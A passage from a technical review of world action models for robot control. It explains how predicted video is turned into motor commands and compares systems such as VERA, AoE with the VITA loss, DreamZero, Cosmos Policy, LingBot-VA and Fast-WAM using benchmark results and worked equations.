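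In practice, the future has to be predicted, and the predictions contain errors. The split still does better, roughly, as long as the squared bias from these errors is smaller than Δ. In the example, the split stays well ahead with a bias of 0.3 (0.09 when squared) but falls behind with a bias of 0.7 (0.49 when squared). Extra action-free video of the task can reduce the bias. The ICML conference version of *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?* adds that prediction also introduces variance.

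In four simple navigation tasks on a flat map, direct imitation needed three times as many human demonstrations as the split method on average to match its performance, and five times in the worst case. On a 36-second route through a 3D video game, it needed 66% more demonstrations to reach 80% success. The predictor in these tests was simple and used the same demonstrations, so the gain did not depend on extra video. None of the tasks involved a robot or a video generator. The theorem also covers only models that output a single best action. Schäfer and colleagues expect the same mechanism to apply to policies that output a distribution, as most current robot policies do, but they have not proved it.

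### From pixel motion to motor commands

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies*, built VERA, a modern version of the split. Its planner is a 14-billion-parameter model from the Wan family, trained further on robot video without action data. The planner predicts four latent frames from six latent frames of history. The robot acts on only the first predicted frame, and the planner then predicts again from the new camera images.

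Earlier inverse dynamics models were mostly plain networks that took two frames and output an action. Li and colleagues found that these become inaccurate when labelled data is short or the robot has many joints. Their replacement uses an idea from classical robotics, the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how far each point on a robot moves for a small change in each command. A network looks at one image and predicts such a matrix for every pixel p:

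δp = J(p, o) δa

Here δa is a small change in the robot's n commands, δp is the resulting movement of the pixel across the image, and J has two rows and n columns. Each training example is a pair of frames and the action between them. An off-the-shelf program measures how each pixel moved between the frames (the optical flow), and the network learns to predict that flow from the action and to recover the action from the flow.

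At run time the calculation goes backwards. The program measures the flow v(p) between two generated frames and finds the command that best explains it:

δâ = argmin over δa of Σₚ ‖J(p, o) δa − v(p)‖² + λ‖δa‖²

The small penalty λ prevents extreme commands when the visible motion gives little information about some joint. Suppose one command moves the gripper sideways, and J is 4 pixels per centimetre at three points on the gripper and 0 on the wall behind it. The generated clip shows the three points moving by 7, 8 and 9 pixels. Without the penalty, the best-fitting command is 4 × (7 + 8 + 9) / (3 × 4²) = 2 centimetres. Flicker on the wall in the generated video doesn't change this result, because no command can move the wall.

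Li and colleagues kept the same planner but replaced this Jacobian model with a plain image-pair network like UniPi's. In simulation, success fell from 92.5% to 74.4% on pushing a T-shaped block, from 94.0% to zero on a seven-joint Panda arm, and from 70.0% to zero on a 16-joint Allegro hand turning a cube between its fingers. On a toy finger with five joints, the Jacobian model needed about half as much data as the image-pair network to reach the same accuracy.

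Some of this gain may come simply from using optical flow. A plain network given the flow as input recovered the Panda arm's actions with less error than the Jacobian model (0.09 against 0.19), though it did worse on the other three robots. The closed-loop comparison did not include this network.

For a real Panda arm, the researchers trained the planner on 39,816 successful demonstrations from DROID and the inverse model on the matching recorded actions. The real-arm results therefore show that separating the planner from the inverse model works, but not that it reduces the number of action labels needed. The real Allegro hand needed much less data, between 60 and 217 recorded episodes. A single planner, trained on footage of both robots, drove the arm and the hand through a separate inverse model for each.

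On simple instructions to push or pick up a named object, DreamZero succeeded 90% of the time, VERA 60% and π0.5 30%, all with checkpoints trained on DROID. In VERA's failures, the generated video usually showed the task done correctly, but the arm failed to follow it. On instructions that required some reasoning, such as "push the button on top of the paper", VERA remained reliable, while DreamZero and π0.5 often went for the wrong object. VERA also found a button that a wall hid from two of the three cameras, but DreamZero failed to find it in its own predicted video.

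Li and colleagues take this as a sign that training a video model to output actions weakens its reasoning. But the models also differ in pretraining and in how they use past frames, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of action training. Like other inverse models that work from images, VERA cannot infer force, and it becomes inaccurate when a movement produces little visible motion.

Other systems use this split too, including mimic-video and a two-armed system from Rhoda AI. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) has the video model do part of the translator's job. The user shows only the desired motion of an object, such as the mug rising, and the model fills in a robot movement that would produce it. Fine-tuning for this used 15 hours of video. The same model can also predict how the scene responds to a given robot movement.

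### Whether generated video is accurate enough to follow

Several groups have traced failures to the generated frames. *TC-IDM* (2026) describes the step from pixels to actions as unreliable when the video contains visual artefacts, hidden parts or objects that bend. *EVA* (2026) found that glitches in a generated clip came with sudden jumps in the inferred commands, especially for the gripper and the joint nearest the hand. *StableIDM* (2026) compared inverse models on a real robot that followed videos from one fixed generator. A model designed to cope with an arm partly out of view achieved 53.8% grasp success, against 42.3% for the strongest alternative. Both models' success was limited by objects passing through each other in the videos.

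Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, tested whether failures on unfamiliar tasks come from the generated video or from the inverse dynamics model that recovers actions from it. They trained one inverse dynamics model, froze it, and changed only the video it received. If the model recovers working actions from real recordings of an unfamiliar task but not from generated video of the same task, the problem is in the generated video.

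Align Once, Evaluate Everywhere (AoE) is a model with about 1.14 billion parameters, trained on 9,637 hours of data: 5,157 from real robots, 3,758 from simulation and 722 from first-person human video. It takes two images from an external camera and the robot's current state, and outputs 12 numbers per arm. Four give the gripper's start and end positions in the image, one gives the change in its distance from the camera, six describe how it rotates, and one indicates whether it opens or closes.

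AoE predicts the gripper's movement in pixels and depth rather than in the usual 3D coordinates, which depend on where each laboratory put its origin and so give the same movement different numbers in different setups. Geometry then converts the prediction to metres. If the camera's focal length is 250 pixels and the gripper is half a metre away, a shift of 25 pixels to the right at constant depth is a movement of 25 × 0.5 / 250 = 0.05 metres. The conversion requires a calibrated camera but no learning.

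Zhao and colleagues trained the video models Cosmos and Wan2.2 on LIBERO-90, a large set of LIBERO tasks, after removing every task in the test. They then tested on 2,000 starting positions from LIBERO's four standard suites. For RoboTwin 2.0, they trained on 25 tasks, tested on the other 25, and then swapped the groups. They used LIBERO-Plus to measure the effect of altered scenes. The table gives success rates in percent. The last two rows show results with an added training loss, which the next subsection explains.

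| Source of the actions | LIBERO, unseen tasks | RoboTwin Easy, unseen tasks | RoboTwin Hard, unseen tasks | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed | 72.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.2 |
| Recorded video, through AoE | 57.0 | 65.3 | 60.7 | 47.0 |
| Cosmos video, through AoE | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Wan2.2 video, through AoE | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Cosmos with VITA, through AoE | 51.7 | 57.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
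| Wan2.2 with VITA, through AoE | 47.0 | 59.6 | 40.4 | 29.9 |

Replaying the recorded commands gives a practical upper limit on the success rate, and AoE achieved most of that rate from recorded video. The gap was largest on LIBERO-Long, where tasks have several stages (29.2% against 57.8% for replay). With generated video, almost no attempts succeeded. A further test tried 50 different generated videos from the same starting position and counted a success if any one of them worked. This raised the LIBERO success rates only to 5.9% for Cosmos and 4.6% for Wan2.2.

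A further check ruled out several technical explanations. On 300 cases where the recorded actions worked and the gripper was visible, AoE succeeded 93.7% of the time from recorded images, 91.3% from recorded images that the video autoencoder had compressed and rebuilt, and 2.0% from generated images. A separate method based on geometry alone succeeded 92.0% of the time from recorded images and 3.0% from generated ones.

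Three raters watched 200 video clips from each source without knowing which source a clip came from. They rated 77.0% of the Cosmos clips as plausible and thought that 67.5% showed the task completed, but only 0.5% succeeded when a simulated robot carried out the movements. Three standard image-similarity scores also predicted success poorly, at between 0.55 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the actions that AoE recovered from the generated and recorded frames predicted it better, at 0.79.

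Zhao and colleagues found the errors concentrated at the gripper, which often looked flat, had fingers in impossible positions or touched things that were not in the scene. The models used much of their capacity on the background. To test this diagnosis, the researchers pasted correct pixels from recordings into short generated clips. Correcting the background raised the success rate from 1.5% to 3.0%, correcting the gripper raised it to 18.5%, and correcting the region where gripper and object meet raised it to 32.0%.

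They also ran the reverse test by damaging recorded video. Shifting the contact region by four pixels cut success from 75.5% to 23.0%, although raters still found 86.0% of the clips plausible. An equally large edit to the background left success at 72.5%. For the camera in the example above, four pixels is 8 millimetres, enough to miss the handle of a mug.

VERA's videos, by contrast, were mostly good enough, and its translator was the weak point. A likely explanation for the disagreement is that VERA's planner had trained on nearly 40,000 demonstrations with the same type of arm, and that it corrects its prediction after every short movement. Zhao and colleagues' models predicted the future from the initial view, on tasks they had never trained on. The choice of translator does not explain the disagreement, because Zhao and colleagues also ran their Wan2.2 videos through VERA's type of inverse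 model, and success on LIBERO-Plus was still only 1.8%.

### Training the video model through the inverse model

If the frozen inverse model can detect bad frames, it can also help to fix them. AoE is a flow-matching model, so its output is a velocity. Let f(o, o′) be its output for the present frame and a recorded future frame, f(o, ô′) its output when the future frame is generated, and v the correct velocity, which comes from the recorded action. The vision-to-action loss (VITA) is

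L = ‖f(o, ô′) − f(o, o′)‖² + ‖f(o, ô′) − v‖²

The first term, the matching loss, is small when AoE recovers the same action from the generated frame as from the recorded one. The second, the ground-truth loss, is small when the recovered action matches the one the robot took. Training adds L to the video model's usual loss and passes the error back through AoE and the generated pixels to the video model's weights, while AoE's weights stay fixed. The implementation also includes a lightly weighted term that compares pixels around the gripper.

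For small errors, the matching loss penalises each pixel according to how strongly it affects the recovered action. Suppose two pixels are both wrong by 0.5. One is on a finger, where AoE's output changes by 2 per unit of error, and the other is on the wall, where it changes by 0.1. Treated separately, they add (2 × 0.5)² = 1 and (0.1 × 0.5)² = 0.0025 to the loss. A plain squared pixel loss would give 0.25 for each.

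VITA raised success on unseen LIBERO tasks from 0.3% to 47.0% for Wan2.2 and from 0.4% to 51.7% for Cosmos, close to the 57.0% that AoE reached from recorded video. Without VITA, Cosmos needed about 50 demonstrations of each test task to reach 54.2%, and it reached only 29.6% with ten. The runs with demonstrations used a different starting checkpoint and fewer trials, so the comparison is approximate.

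To test whether the video model had only learned to produce frames tailored to AoE, Zhao and colleagues gave the same VITA-trained Wan2.2 videos to two other inverse models. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 1.8% to 26.8% with VERA's type of model and from 0.9% to 30.8% with one from an earlier system called DreamGen, so most of the improvement is in the video. Both inverse models had trained in the test environments, so these results are a fair check on the videos but not evidence about transfer to new tasks.

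VITA gives up part of the split's original advantage, because its ground-truth loss requires recorded actions while the video model trains. The researchers tested the matching loss and the ground-truth loss separately and together on LingBot-VA, which predicts video and actions together. On LIBERO-Plus, the matching loss alone raised success only from 35.1% to 36.7%, while the ground-truth loss alone raised it to 45.5% and both raised it to 47.2%. On RoboTwin Hard, success was 19.2% without VITA, 23.9% and 24.7% with one loss each, and 31.6% with both. The matching loss still works when the gripper is out of view and the ground-truth loss has nothing to measure.

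VITA also helped Fast-WAM, which doesn't generate future frames when it acts, so the benefit came purely through training. Fast-WAM's success rate rose from 51.5% to 55.9% on LIBERO-Plus and, after training only on tidy scenes, from 9.3% to 17.5% on RoboTwin Hard. The gains were smaller under familiar conditions, where LingBot-VA went from 98.5% to 99.0% on LIBERO and from 84.9% to 91.8% on RoboTwin.

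VITA raised Fast-WAM's success rate on unseen LIBERO tasks from 11.2% to 23.6%. Using the same extra computation to train Fast-WAM on its ordinary losses gave 11.5%, so the gain didn't come just from longer training. Fast-WAM with VITA still solved about half as many unseen tasks as the two-stage pipeline of Wan2.2, VITA and AoE. AoE added 9,637 hours of its own action data to that pipeline, so the gap doesn't show that two stages are inherently better.

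### What a reusable inverse model needs

Zhao and colleagues trained a second version of AoE that predicted ordinary 3D positions. It had a lower training loss than the camera-space version (0.026 against 0.047) but twice the validation error. On unseen tasks it succeeded 0.0% of the time, and 2.3% after ten examples from the new environment, while the camera-space version scored 29.2% and 37.8%. The 3D version had memorised the coordinate conventions of its training environments. The 29.2% equals AoE's score on LIBERO-Long, so the ablation probably used only that suite.

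The amount of data mattered as much as the format. As the training set grew from 500 to 9,500 hours, the average gripper position error fell from 12.6 pixels to 3.6, and the success rate from recorded video of unseen tasks rose from 1.7% to 57.0%. Training with a weak inverse model also hurt performance. LingBot-VA did worse on LIBERO-Plus with VITA than without it until AoE had trained on somewhere between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of data. Letting AoE keep learning alongside the video model removed most of the benefit of a larger dataset.

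These numbers suggest that learning inverse dynamics doesn't always take little data. A model for one robot and a few known tasks can need very little, and VERA used at most 217 episodes for its real Allegro hand. But AoE, which transfers to unseen tasks without retraining, used more hours of real-robot data than Open X-Embodiment or AgiBot World contains. Collecting that much data once may be worthwhile if many groups can use the trained model, which Zhao and colleagues plan to release.

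All of AoE's tests took place in simulation, with a calibrated external camera. The model has no wrist camera, so it fails when the gripper stays out of view for long or something blocks the camera. When LIBERO-Plus added sensor noise to the images, AoE's success rate from recorded video fell to 0.0%, and VERA's and DreamGen's inverse models reached only 0.9% and 3.6%.

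## Predicting video and robot actions in one model

The pipelines in the previous section pass finished frames from one network to another, and either network can limit performance. A joint model generates the frames and the commands together. For example, DreamZero, by Ye and colleagues, outputs a short clip and the commands that go with it.

### Inputs and factorisation

DreamZero's inputs are the camera frames up to the present, the instruction, and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. To Wan's own encoders, Ye and colleagues added only a small encoder for the robot's state, another for noisy actions, and a decoder that converts the transformer's output into action velocities. The model learns the distribution

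p(o′, a | o, l, q) = p(o′ | o, l, q) × p(a | o, o′, q)

This is the earlier split into video prediction and inverse dynamics, with the robot's state q added. Here o also includes several seconds of past frames.

The equation describes what the network must learn, but DreamZero does not predict video and actions in two separate steps. It denoises them together, so the actions form while the frames are still only partly denoised. Ye and colleagues expected this to keep the actions closer to the video than two separate networks would. Their ablations cover data, model size and the order in which frames appear, but do not compare joint denoising with separate networks.

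### One loss for video and actions

Training divides each recording into up to four chunks. Each chunk gets its own random noise level t, and its frames and its actions share that level. As in ordinary flow matching, z(t) mixes the clean latent frames z₁ with noise z₀, and a(t) mixes the clean actions a₁ with noise a₀. The network u should output both velocities at once:

L = average over chunks of w(t) · ‖u(z(t), a(t); C, l, q, t) − [z₁ − z₀, a₁ − a₀]‖²

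The weight w(t) depends only on the noise level, and C is the clean record of the earlier chunks.

In the earlier gripper example, the correct action was 0.6, the noise was −0.4, and at t = 0.25 the mixture was −0.15 with a velocity of 1.0. Suppose one number in the latent frames has a clean value of 0.2 and a noise value of 1.0. At the same t, its mixture is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.8 and its velocity is −0.8. If the network predicts velocities of 0.8 for the action and −0.5 for the frame number, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09. With a weight of 1, these two numbers add 0.13 to the loss.

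Several earlier WAMs drew separate noise levels for video and actions. Ye and colleagues used the same level for both because the model then learned faster early in training. But with a shared level, cutting the number of denoising steps leaves noise in the frames, which degrades the actions.

The network is trained with teacher forcing. When it denoises the third chunk, the clean record C contains the true first and second chunks from the recording, not the network's own predictions of them. The formula in the paper includes past actions in C, but the control loop stores only past frames. Ye and colleagues kept past actions out of the loop so that errors in old commands would not affect new ones.

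### One chunk in numbers

On the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot, a chunk holds 48 commands at 30 per second, which is 1.6 seconds of movement. The video runs at 5 frames per second, so the same 1.6 seconds contain eight frames, or one for every six commands. Wan compresses the video fourfold in time, so each chunk has two latent frames, which worked better than one in early tests.

The model's memory consists of four chunks plus the opening frame, which the autoencoder encodes alone. Each chunk has two latent frames, or eight ordinary frames, so the memory covers 33 frames, or 6.6 seconds at 5 frames per second. The Franka arm takes 15 commands per second, so each of its 1.6-second chunks holds 24 commands.

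At the start of a task, the autoencoder encodes the first camera image, and the transformer stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process old frames again for later frames. The program then draws random noise for two latent frames and 48 commands and denoises them together from t = 0 to t = 1. A filter smooths the commands, and the robot executes them.

Next, the program discards the predicted frames and caches encodings of the images that the cameras actually recorded. If the predicted clip ends with the gripper around the mug's handle but the real gripper stopped a centimetre short, the next chunk starts from images that show the gap, and the new commands can close it.

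### Why real frames stop errors from accumulating

An ordinary autoregressive video generator makes each chunk of video from the one before. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) explains that such videos drift because the generator trains on true history but has to generate from its own predictions, so early errors affect everything after them. If each chunk moved the gripper 3 millimetres too far left, the gripper would be 3 centimetres off after ten chunks. The generator would also be working from a history unlike any in its training.

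After each chunk, the robot can replace the model's predicted frames with real camera frames, so errors in those predictions don't carry over into the next chunk, and the context has the same form at run time as in training. This corrects only the model's record of the scene. The robot can still make mistakes within a 1.6-second chunk, and if it knocks the mug over, the new frames will show a situation that the demonstrations may never have included.

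Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, measured what happens when predicted frames stay in a model's memory. Their model, LingBot-VA, can plan the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, before the current chunk's real frames exist. When the model used its own predicted frames instead, success on the easy version of RoboTwin 2.0 was 74.3%, compared with 92.9% when the robot waited for each plan. On three-stage tasks, success was 32.9%, compared with 93.2%. The video network tended to continue its predicted clip smoothly and ignore the last real image.

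Li and colleagues fixed this with an extra forward dynamics step. The model takes the latest real frame and the commands being executed, predicts the resulting frames, and plans from those. The success rate returned to 90.4% overall and 85.6% on three-stage tasks. So a prediction in memory did little harm as long as the model had just derived it from a real image and the actual commands.

### Frames in order or all at once

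Wan generates all the frames of a clip together (bidirectional generation), while DreamZero generates chunks in time order (autoregressive generation). Ye and colleagues also trained a bidirectional version of DreamZero and compared the two, using the same three easy tasks and shortened training as in their comparison of backbone sizes. Both versions reached 50% task progress, with a standard error of 6.3 points for the autoregressive version and 14.4 for the bidirectional one. The standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so the true gap could be up to about 30 points in either direction.

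The two versions differed more clearly in smoothness and speed. The robot moved much more smoothly with the autoregressive version, which Ye and colleagues attribute to training on long sequences of actions in one pass. That version also produced actions three to four times faster because of the cache.

Their other reason for choosing time order concerns captions. A recording of "put the black objects into the drawer" may last 20 seconds, but a bidirectional model generates clips of fixed length. If a clip covers only the first few seconds, the caption describes events that the clip doesn't contain, and in an internal benchmark this made the model much worse at following instructions. The usual fix is to spread the frames from the clip's starting point to the end of the task. With 33 frames, that means 1.65 frames per second for a clip that starts at the beginning, but 6.6 for one that starts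 5 seconds before the end. The same arm movement then looks four times slower in the second clip, which makes it hard to learn which command goes with which change in the picture. An autoregressive model can keep the true frame rate because the earlier frames show how far the task has progressed.

Outside robotics, generating video frames in order can reduce quality. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) trained in-order and bidirectional versions of a 2-billion-parameter video generator on about 4 million five-second clips. The in-order version scored 71.14 on VBench, a test of video quality, and the bidirectional one scored 77.28. DreamZero's comparison is too noisy to show whether robots have a similar loss in performance. Their loss may be smaller, since real camera images remove the drift that occurs when a generator runs on its own output.

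### Cosmos Policy: actions as frames

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, adds no new network parts. It starts from the 2-billion-parameter generator Cosmos-Predict2 and writes everything the robot needs as extra latent frames. For a robot with a wrist camera and two fixed cameras, the sequence has 11 of them:

- a blank frame
- the robot's current state
- three current images
- the action chunk
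- the robot's future state
- three future images
- a value, which estimates the eventual reward on a scale from 0 to 1

A chunk of 50 commands for 14 joints contains 700 numbers, far fewer than a latent frame. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image would give a latent frame of 28 × 28 × 16 = 12,544 numbers. The program scales the commands to between −1 and 1, then copies them until they fill the frame, nearly 18 times in this example. After denoising, it averages the copies and reverses the scaling. The blank frame fills the first position, which the autoencoder treats differently from the rest. The researchers repeat each real image four times so that every camera view gets its own latent frame.

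The frames that stay clean during training determine what the model learns. In half of each batch, the model receives the current state and images and predicts everything else. In a quarter, it also receives the actions, which trains forward dynamics. In the remaining quarter, it receives everything but the value and predicts the value. One set of weights can therefore propose actions, predict their results and rank them.

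Cosmos Policy needs only one stage of training on the robot's own demonstrations, but it required a change to the noise levels used in training. Cosmos-Predict2 trains mostly at low noise levels, while generation starts at a very high one. The resulting early mistakes matter little in a video but a lot in a motor command, so Cosmos Policy draws 30% of its training examples from a range that extends to very high noise. In simulation, training without the future images, state and value lowered average success by 1.5 points, and starting from random weights lowered it by 3.9. On a real shirt-folding task, the model with random starting weights scored 80.8, 18.7 points below the full version, and its movements were jerky.

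Cosmos Policy sees only the present moment, with no memory of earlier ones, and predicts a single future instant at the end of the action chunk, two seconds ahead on the real robot. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey, describes another trade-off. The link between actions and outcomes stays inside the latent sequence, so engineers can't check contact or safety limits separately without adding extra components.

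### LingBot-VA: video first, then actions

LingBot-VA generates the video first and then the actions, which keeps the two factors of the WAM formula separate within one model. Li and colleagues prefer this split because, they argue, a plain policy has to learn to recognise scenes, predict physics and control motors from a single training signal.

The video part is Wan2.2-5B. The action part is a second transformer with the same number of layers but a quarter of the width, and it adds about 350 million parameters. The two have separate weights but share attention, an arrangement called a mixture of transformers. The sequence alternates between one frame and the four commands that follow it. At run time, the model usually generates four frames and then the 16 commands that go with them.

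Unlike UniPi's inverse model, which takes two frames, the action part also uses the earlier frames and commands. This history usually shows whether a closed gripper already holds something, which can be unclear from two frames alone.

The action part does not need finished video frames. Li and colleagues mixed noise into the video in half of the training examples, so that the action part learned to work from noisy frames. At run time, they stop denoising the video at t = 0.6, after three steps, and use ten steps for the much smaller action chunk. Starting the action part from random weights made training unstable, so the researchers shrank the pretrained video weights to the action part's smaller width and multiplied them by √(3072/768) = 2 to keep the outputs on the same scale. The successor, LingBot-VA 2.0, gives the video part more capacity through a sparse mixture of experts, in which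 only some of the network's parts process each token. Zhang and colleagues kept the action part dense because control needs stability.

| | DreamZero | Cosmos Policy | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the actions | tokens in the video transformer | a latent frame | a second, narrower transformer |
| Order of generation | together | together, or in sequence when planning | video, then actions |
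| Memory | 6.6 seconds | none | all earlier frames and commands |
| Predicted future | two latent frames over 1.6 seconds | one instant, up to 2 seconds ahead | four frames |

### Separate action experts

Many other systems attach an action expert that passes nothing back to the video transformer, so engineers can freeze the video transformer while the expert learns, and it still works as an ordinary video generator.

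The drawback of one-way attention is that the predicted video can't respond to the actions. *ChangeWAM* (2026) tested this on 40 LIBERO tasks by giving a model the recorded commands and then a version with every movement halved. Without a path from actions to video, the two predicted clips were bit-for-bit identical in all 160 comparisons. With the path switched on, every pair differed. A model with one-way attention can still choose actions, but it can't predict what would happen if the robot did something else.

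### Controlled comparisons of the designs

Comparing published systems says little about these choices, because their backbones and data differ too. Yu and colleagues held those fixed and varied only the order of generation and the attention between future frames and future actions. Averaged over four LIBERO suites, generating video and then actions succeeded 98.6% of the time, generating both together 97.6%, and generating them with no exchange 98.0%. The reverse order, actions and then video, scored 96.8%. It corresponds to the other way of splitting the joint distribution, into a plain policy and a forward dynamics model:

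p(o′, a | o, l) = p(a | o, l) × p(o′ | o, a, l)

On three real two-armed tasks (making toast, finishing a small Rubik's cube and sorting cups), generating video and then actions averaged 92.1%, and generating both together averaged 91.9%. Both scores are so close to the maximum that these tests could hardly have shown a difference between the designs.

The designs differ more when tested on altered scenes. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of one model on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of such scenes. The version that generated video and actions jointly scored 16.14 points higher than one whose actions had no access to the predicted frames. On RoboCasa-GR1, a humanoid benchmark with familiar conditions, the joint version scored 2.33 points lower. The best of the six on LIBERO-Plus alternated frames and actions in strict time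 order, as LingBot-VA does, and succeeded 77.33% of the time. When Tang and colleagues kept the frames in order but let every action use the whole predicted clip, success rose to 79.84%. So the order of the frames seems to matter more than hiding later frames from the actions.

A smaller test on real data, which did not involve running a robot, supports the same conclusion. On held-out DROID recordings, the time-ordered version predicted the operators' actions with a squared error of 0.0666, against 0.0730 for the version without access to future frames.

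### When the predicted video is wrong

Ye and colleagues trace most of DreamZero's failures to the predicted video rather than to the actions. Asked to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard, the model generated a clip in which the left arm passed the marker to the right arm, and the robot did the same. In another run, the robot had to open an oven before handling some bread, but the predicted clip showed it picking up the bread first. The robot followed the clip and got stuck at the oven door with its gripper full. In VERA's failures, by contrast, the video was usually right and the arm failed to follow it.

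Ye and colleagues conclude that a better video backbone would directly improve the robot's performance. The matching clips don't quite prove this, because one network produces both the video and the actions, so a single misreading of the instruction could spoil both. Tang and colleagues tested the link more directly by changing the predicted frames while the model was running. Mixing in noise, at up to half strength, changed the actions by less than 1%. Swapping the order of the two predicted frames changed them by 13% to 14% in altered scenes and cut success by 24 to 32 points. The actions therefore depend on the predicted video, but mostly on the order of its frames. Picking up the bread before opening the oven is also an ordering error, though on a much longer timescale than two frames.

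*Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) checked whether the actions that a model predicts would produce the changes that it also predicts. Across many tasks, the two agreed more closely in successful runs than in failed ones, which would not happen if every failed robot had accurately carried out a bad plan. The check can miss failures in which the robot barely moves, because the predicted future is then nearly static and easy to get right, so the agreement looks good.

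The action part can also be less general than the factorisation suggests. Yu and colleagues retrained their video-then-actions model on four new tasks, then put the old, frozen action part back. If that part had learned true inverse dynamics, the new video should have been enough. The model succeeded 88% and 90% of the time on two of the tasks but never on the other two, which required a different grasp. An inverse model without the instruction or the history averaged 84.0% over the four tasks when its training included extra simulator data in which the robot tried many different actions from the same starting point, but only 21.5% with demonstrations alone. Demonstrations mostly contain the one movement that works, so a model can learn habits instead of the link between movement and image.

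### Precision and long tasks

DreamZero remains weak at tasks that require accuracy finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. Ye and colleagues blame imitation learning in general, and training data that favours variety over many repetitions of one delicate movement. The data may be the larger problem, because two other models beat π0.5 at delicate tasks after training on demonstrations of those exact tasks. Cosmos Policy was much more reliable at putting a candy in a ziploc bag, with a tolerance of millimetres, after 45 demonstrations, and LingBot-VA was better at inserting tubes and picking up screws.

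DreamZero's 6.6-second memory can be too short for long tasks. If a robot has to wipe a plate six times and each wipe takes two seconds, the first wipe is out of memory before the fifth ends. Ye and colleagues did not test tasks that depend on memory, but they suggest either a separate planner that breaks a job into steps or a model with a much longer context.

LingBot-VA takes the second route by keeping its history in the cache. Li and colleagues tested it on that plate task and on a search for a block in one of two boxes. In the search, the robot first opens the right-hand box, which is empty, and a policy without memory then has an even chance of opening it again. LingBot-VA did far better than π0.5 on both tasks, although the two models differ in much more than memory.

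## Whether the model must predict the future while the robot acts

The joint models described so far are slow because they run a large video generator several times for every decision. On a single GPU, without special engineering, DreamZero takes about 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of motion. A robot that waited for each result would stand still for more than three-quarters of the time and act on camera images nearly six seconds old. Ye and colleagues still predict video but made the computation faster. Other groups have asked whether a robot needs predicted video after training, and in 2026 they published answers that appear to contradict each other.

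### From 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds

The first change was to let the motion controller keep executing the newest chunk while the model computes the next one from the latest images, so the robot no longer waits. The next chunk only has to arrive before the current one runs out. That requirement alone would allow 1.6 seconds for the computation, but Ye and colleagues aimed for under 200 milliseconds because a late chunk is based on old images.

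The other changes cut the time per chunk. DreamZero uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at every denoising step, once with the instruction and once without, and uses the difference to make the output follow the instruction more closely. Putting the two runs on separate GPUs cut the time per step by 47%. The velocities also often point in almost the same direction from one denoising step to the next. When they do, the program reuses the last velocity for a few steps instead of running the network, so only about four of the 16 steps need a full run.

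The table gives the reported speed-ups on NVIDIA's GB200 chips relative to an older H100. The times are calculated from the 5.7-second starting point, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Speed-up | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1× | 5.2 s |
| Guidance runs on two GPUs | 1.8× | 3.2 s |
| Reused velocities | 5.4× | 1.1 s |
| Compiled code | 10.9× | 0.52 s |
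| Faster attention and scheduling | 14.8× | 0.39 s |
| Mostly four-bit numbers | 16.6× | 0.34 s |
| One denoising step instead of four | 38× | 0.15 s |

Only the last change clearly lowers performance. On a table-clearing task, DreamZero reached 83% task progress with four steps and 52% with one. The drop comes from training frames and actions at the same noise level. To fix this, Ye and colleagues add a final training stage, DreamZero-Flash, with separate noise levels, so that the model is trained to predict clean actions from noisy frames. The noise level is set by t, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The actions' t is still drawn uniformly from this range, but the frames' t is 1 − η, with η drawn from a Beta(7, 1) distribution, which lowers the frames' average t from 0.5 to 0.125.

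Flash reached 74% in a single step. Both one-step results have standard errors of about 10 points, so the 22-point recovery is probably real, but the remaining 9-point loss could be chance. With all the changes, DreamZero makes about seven decisions per second on two GB200s, while VLAs can exceed 20 on a consumer GPU.

Ye and colleagues also tried generating the actions without the video, but this saved very little time. DreamZero generates actions and video frames with the same 14-billion-parameter transformer, and most of the delay comes from the number of layers and denoising steps.

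### Dropping the video after training

The shortcut saves much more when a small action expert produces the commands. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, set out the cost of the two designs. Let K be the number of denoising steps, C_vid the cost of running the video transformer once over the current and future frames, C_cur the cost of running it over the current frame alone, and C_act the cost of one step of the action expert. A model that denoises the future alongside the actions pays, for each chunk,

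K·C_vid + K·C_act

and a model that processes only the current frame pays

C_cur + K·C_act

The video transformer is much larger than the other network and processes far more tokens, so K·C_vid dominates the first sum. With a 5-billion-parameter backbone, ten steps and one consumer GPU, the first design took 286.9 milliseconds per chunk and the second took 62.0.

In March, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) argued in *Fast-WAM* for the design that needs less computation. They suspected that predicting video helps a robot mainly by improving what the network learns in training. Fast-WAM therefore trains on both video and actions, but an attention mask stops the action tokens from using the future frames, which serve only the video loss. When the robot acts, the model omits these frames, runs the video transformer once over the current frame, and reuses the resulting features for all ten steps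 of the action expert.

For comparison, Yuan and colleagues built two versions that do generate the future and one that was never trained on video prediction. All four start from Wan2.2-5B. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Version | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, current frame only | 97.6 | 91.8 |
| Generates video and actions together | 98.5 | 90.6 |
| Generates video first, then actions | 98.0 | 91.3 |
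| Current frame only, no video loss in training | 93.5 | 83.8 |

Removing the video loss lowered scores by 4 to 8 points, while removing the generated future barely lowered them. Results were similar on a real towel-folding task with 60 hours of demonstrations, where the version without the video loss succeeded 10% of the time, far below the other three. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 810 for the version that generates video first.

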